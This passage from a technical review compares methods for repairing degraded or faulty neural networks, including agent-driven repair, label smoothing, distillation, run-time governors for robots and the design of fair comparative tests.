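Inverted brightness resembles case B. The fault replaces each pixel value x with 1 − x, and the exact repair reverses the signs of the first layer's weights and adjusts a stored constant. A reversed sign in one layer is the closest equivalent of case A, but it was easier to repair than the two-weight toy network suggests. In the segmentation model, the scripts achieved a median recovery fraction of 0.84, because re-estimating the statistics of later normalisation layers, which the toy network lacks, largely compensated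 for the fault.

The agent usually needed a record of normal activations to find a fault. ResNet-50 stores the variance v of each channel c in each normalisation layer from its original training. If v̂ is the variance measured on new images, the deviation of a layer is

d = median over c of |ln(v̂_c / v_c)|

A channel whose variance has fallen from 4 to 1 has a value of 1.39. The fault probably begins at the first layer whose d is clearly higher than that of the layers before it.

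Vision transformers store no such record. In a test on 12 faulty ones, the agent repaired 4 and wrongly declared another 4 healthy. When the researchers supplied activation statistics from a fault-free copy, it repaired 8 and wrongly declared none healthy.

Training can also leave a usable record in the weights. One fault added 6 to an object detector's bias for the answer "background". Each bias has the same gradient as its logit, which is the predicted probability minus the target. The predicted probabilities and the targets each add up to 1, so the gradients add up to 0. Ordinary gradient descent therefore keeps the sum of the biases at its starting value, which is normally close to zero. In the damaged detector the sum was 6.03, and two of the three agents used this to correct the fault without labels.

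An agent isn't always necessary. After the main tests, the researchers wrote a new script using what the agent had discovered. The script repaired 30 of 48 faulty segmentation and detection models, while the agent repaired 33. On five further types of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script only 4, but the researchers had deliberately chosen faults that the script didn't cover.

The generic repairs could also damage healthy models. Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of fault-free classifiers by 1.9 to 13 points, whereas the agent left all 21 fault-free models unchanged. Over the whole study, the agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models. The faults were artificial and nearly all had an exact inverse, so the agent might do worse on the less orderly damage caused by compression or ageing hardware.

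The study did not test distillation. The closest method used gradient descent to match a faulty transformer's activation statistics to those of a fault-free copy. This method and two related scripts failed to repair any of the 12 transformers, and the highest recovery fraction was 0.46. Distillation might do better because a reference's output for each image contains far more information than statistics averaged over many images.

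### Faults in the training data

*The Fault in Our Data Stars* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2022) compares ways to train image classifiers on faulty data. The comparison is sometimes relevant to the choice between distillation and smoothing, but training on faulty data is a different problem from repairing a degraded network. The researchers mislabelled, repeated or removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the training examples in three image collections.

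One of their methods was label smoothing, which softens the training labels instead of averaging outputs over time. With K classes, it changes a label p_i to

q_i = (1 − α)·p_i + α/K

With three classes and α = 0.1, the label (0, 1, 0) becomes (0.033, 0.933, 0.033). A wrong label then pulls the network less strongly towards the wrong answer. The experiments used a variant in which the network determines how the small probabilities are divided among the other classes.

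In one test, the researchers mislabelled 10% of a set of chest X-rays, which lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 90% to 55%. Of the images that the cleanly trained network had classified correctly, 5% were misclassified after training on the mislabelled set with label smoothing, 5% with an ensemble of five networks and 13% with distillation. Across all the tests, ensembles were the most resilient, followed by label smoothing.

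Distillation had mixed results because its reference had learned from the same faulty data. On traffic signs, a distilled ResNet-50 had the highest accuracy when the data were clean (97%). With 30% or more of the labels wrong, it did worse than a network trained without any protection. Chan and colleagues conclude that the student could no longer filter out the reference's mistakes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how distillation from a clean reference compares with the other methods.

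Label smoothing doesn't always hold up better when the data change after training. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested this on programs that classify encrypted internet traffic. Over a year, both the reference and its students lost about 20 points of average classification score. The students trained with label smoothing fell further behind the reference, while the others did not. Distillation did not prevent the decline, and it was no better at detecting unfamiliar traffic than training the same small network directly and adjusting its temperature afterwards.

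### Distilling a run-time rule into the weights

An operator without a clean network may still know a rule that corrects the damaged one. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) proposes applying such a rule while a robot operates and then training the robot's control network to behave as if the rule were in place.

One of Howard's examples is a robot that faces two equally good routes. Tiny changes in their estimated costs make it switch repeatedly between them, so it hardly moves. A small program, which Howard calls a governor, sits between the control network and the motors and makes the robot commit to a route for a fixed number of steps. A related rule allows a new plan only if

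cost of new plan ≤ cost of current plan − Δ

where Δ is the smallest improvement worth a change. With Δ = 2, a robot whose current plan costs 50 ignores a plan that costs 49 but accepts one that costs 47.

Howard suggests finding these rules by genetic programming, which repeatedly varies small programs and keeps the best. The robot would then operate with the governor active, and the control network would train on the resulting decisions. As the network learned them, the operator could gradually remove the governor. Before accepting the repair, the operator would check that it reduced every measured fault without harming normal tasks. The operator would also keep a few simple safety rules in place.

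Howard did not test the governor or the distillation. The paper's only computation shows how a simulated agent develops a fault. The agent searches for food on a 10-by-10 grid and remembers places where the food was poisonous. In one example, it takes a 12-move route instead of an available 10-move route to avoid such places.

In case B, a rule that subtracts 1 from the faulty reading would give the right output, and a student trained to match that output would learn the same bias as in paired distillation, without any clean readings. If the rule only clipped the reading, the student would learn to halve the weight on x₂ and keep the error of 0.5. Distillation makes a rule permanent but doesn't correct its mistakes. If a rule depends on earlier decisions, such as a commitment to a route, the student must have memory or access to those decisions.

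### What each repair needs

The cheapest repair depends on what the operator saved before the damage occurred.

| Repair | Clean reference | Clean data | Training computation | Delay in use | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Saved weights or starting state | None | None | Loading time, and adaptation starts again | Only with a copy of the values it replaced |
| Smoothing outputs | None | None | None | Slower response to change, or several runs per input | Yes |
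| Dropout masking | None for random masks; a record of normal activations helps to find faulty units | Little or none | None | Many runs for random masks, almost none for a fixed mask | Yes, if the masked weights remain stored |
| Clipping | Recorded ranges | A small set to measure the ranges | None, unless the operator fine-tunes the limits | Very little | Yes for activations; clipped weights need a saved copy |
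| Distillation | A working network or its stored outputs | Repair data, with a clean copy of each input for paired distillation | Many updates, often taking hours | None after training | Only with a copy of the earlier weights |

Distillation can also change behaviour that didn't need repair. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a language model that improved at reasoning and programming during further training but got worse on six other tests. On-policy distillation from an earlier version recovered 81% of the lost scores, but it pulled all of the model's behaviour towards that version, including behaviour that had not deteriorated.

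The repair data in that experiment were 29,988 mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with no examples of translation or of extracting answers from a text. The model still recovered 74–99% of what it had lost on answer extraction. Liu and colleagues choose repair data that match the lost ability, which is safer.

### The design of a fair test

A fair test would give every repair copies of the same damaged networks, with damage to inputs, weights and running state at several levels of severity. Several levels are needed because a repair's benefit can depend on how severe the damage is. *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation* (2026) shows this for two pruned robot controllers. Adding distillation to ordinary training made no significant difference at up to 45% pruning, but it raised one controller's success rate by about 20 points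 at 72–81% pruning.

The comparison should also give every repair the same information, including the same knowledge of the fault. If distillation can use an intact copy of the network, the test should allow a reset to that copy. If it can use clean data, the operator should be able to use the same data to set clipping limits and find faulty units. No method may have access to clean versions of the test inputs, because an operator who had them could run the original network on them.

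Each repair should get the same total computation, including the time spent choosing its settings. A single computation limit could favour either quick or slow repairs, so experimenters should report results at several limits. They should also fix the time allowed per input, since averaging 100 masked runs takes much longer than applying one clipping limit. They should choose all settings on separate faults and fix them before the final test, as Li and colleagues did with their scripts.

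The comparison also needs simple controls. One should train the student on the same data for the same time but without the reference, to isolate what the reference adds. Another should make random changes. In 2023, *Repairing DNN Architecture Are We There Yet* found that a random baseline matched or sometimes beat established tools for correcting design mistakes in neural networks.

The final scores should cover clean inputs, each class separately, and networks that had no fault. For a robot, they should come from complete tasks, because Jia's student passed every check on recorded data but then failed every attempt at the task. If two repaired robots each succeed about half the time, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points requires roughly 390 attempts with each robot.
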